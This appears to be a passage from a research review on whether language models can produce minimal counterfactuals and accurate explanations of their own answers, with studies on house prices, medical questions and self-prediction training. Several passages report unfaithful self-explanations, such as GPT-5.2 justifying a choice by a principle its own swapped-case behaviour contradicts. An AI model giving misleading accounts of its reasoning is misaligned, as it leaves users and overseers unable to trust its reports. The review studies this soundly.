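They also tried three other distance measures with Llama. Two were the weighted measures from the 2017 proposal, and one compared the meanings of the descriptions. The pattern was the same, with validity of 100% under the first prompt and between 12% and 15% under the second. The paper presents this as a test on house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance are identical to its income results for Llama. The test may therefore have used the income questions, where the models did best.

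The task would also be unfair if a model's decision boundary were unstable, because the model couldn't reliably locate it. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, and Llama's answers varied only within a narrow range. Of its invalid counterfactuals, 91.4% stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. Most of these checks covered only one model, so they are less conclusive for the other six.

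When the models had to pick the nearest of four houses by Gower's distance, those that don't reason step by step before answering were right 58% to 72% of the time. The three that do were right at least 98% of the time, so arithmetic can't be the main reason the reasoning models failed.

Mayne and colleagues think the models lack self-prediction, the ability to predict their own answers. They read 30 randomly chosen reasoning records from one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, about house prices. In them, the model compared candidate changes and calculated their distances, but it relied on general assumptions about the housing market and never reasoned about how it would itself answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because such records may not reflect everything that determines an answer.

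The researchers then gave the same model a six-step plan that told it to predict its answer for at least five candidates and adjust each one accordingly. The model followed the plan, but its predictions were often wrong. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers point out that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text or solving problems, not for predicting what it would answer in another conversation.

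### Grids that leave out causal links

The grids contain every combination of values, including unlikely ones such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate or a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms and four bathrooms. The study therefore tests only feature-based minimality, which does not account for the fact that a smaller house would usually have fewer rooms.

This may make some sensible answers look worse. If a model cuts the area of the 8,000-square-foot house to 7,000 and also removes a bedroom, the second change adds (1/4)/4 = 0.06 to the distance. Part of the overshoot could come from keeping the house realistic, but that doesn't explain why o3 so often chose the largest house available.

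Few researchers seem to have asked language models for counterfactuals that follow causal links. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) produced such counterfactuals but used a language model only to write the text. They wrote structural causal models for three settings, including the screening of job applicants' CVs. When they changed a feature, they used Pearl's three-step method to calculate the new values, and the language model then wrote a text to fit them. Because the equations in the causal models determine these values, the texts can serve as a standard for judging other methods.

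One family of the tested methods generates counterfactual texts. Matching, which looks for an existing text similar to the original instead of writing a new one, gave the best results overall. Even the best methods left considerable room for improvement.

Judging causal claims is a related skill, and newer models aren't always better at it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a 100-item test in which models judge whether a counterfactual claim is valid, invalid or conditional on facts not given. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. It scored 20% on invalid claims, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 75%.

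### Evidence from newer models

The seven models in the grid study date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models released in 2026, so the figures above may not describe current systems. Several later studies measure related abilities.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make minimal edits to film reviews and to pairs of sentences. Larger models' edits changed their own answers more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The grid study, by contrast, had found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. One reason for the difference may be that replacing a few emotional words in a review moves it well past the boundary, whereas a house price has to cross a precise threshold.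 The ten models are also older, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the reasons for its answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. An explanation can therefore look better to a reader while describing the model less accurately.

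*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, asking for the smallest realistic change to each case that would make another answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, a model doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, a model changed a young man with a bowel disease into a young woman, but the answer stayed the same.

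The best of the six, MedGemma 27B, succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. The low overall rate may be partly due to the design, because the researchers took the first other option on the list as the target, and no small change may be enough to reach some targets. Language models judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked them.

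The most favourable results come from a study that didn't ask models for counterfactuals. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to explain in words their answers about patients, employees and other cases. Other models then predicted what each of the 18 would answer for a real case that differed in one or two features. The predicting models made between 11% and 37% fewer errors when they read the explanations than when they didn't.

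Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predicting model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Explanations that are useful on average can still be wrong about the specific change a person cares about.

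### Training models to predict their own answers

Training might help if poor self-prediction is the problem. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict how its answer would change without the hint. Its predictions were exactly right in 8.9% of cases before training and 83.4% afterwards. A different model, trained the same way to predict Qwen3-8B's answers, reached only 58.1%, which suggests that a model has some advantage in predicting itself.

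Training can change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that correct explanations therefore can't be prepared once and reused for every model and stage of training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this matters less than one might expect. They trained a model on explanations of its earlier behaviour while discouraging its answers from drifting. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. When drift was not discouraged, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

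Planted hints are an easy case because the part of the input that might matter is known in advance. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that helped another model predict their answers to changed questions. The predictions improved by 35 points when the change was a planted hint, but by only 2 points when the change was more general.

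In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got broader improvement by training models on experiments with ordinary requests. In one experiment, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. They collected many such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did much better on new cases, including a kind of request they hadn't been trained on, and about as well as a stronger model that read the same conversation.

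In this study, however, models predicted themselves no better than other models with the same training predicted them. This conflicts with the results for planted hints and with the 2026 study of verbal explanations, which found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. The training may teach only general lessons about how language models behave, which would still be useful to someone who wants accurate explanations.

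Predicting the effect of a given edit is also easier than finding the smallest edit that works. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the shift was at most 15. They excluded everything in between to get clear cases, but the smallest sufficient change is likely to be an unclear case because it lies at the boundary. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the original task because it trains models to write counterfactuals themselves, but these counterfactuals replace only a single word.

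Entering the suggested change in a new conversation lets a user check whether it flips the answer without relying on the model's self-prediction, at least if the model answers consistently. Checking that no smaller change would have worked requires searching many inputs, which a separate program can do by running the model on each one.
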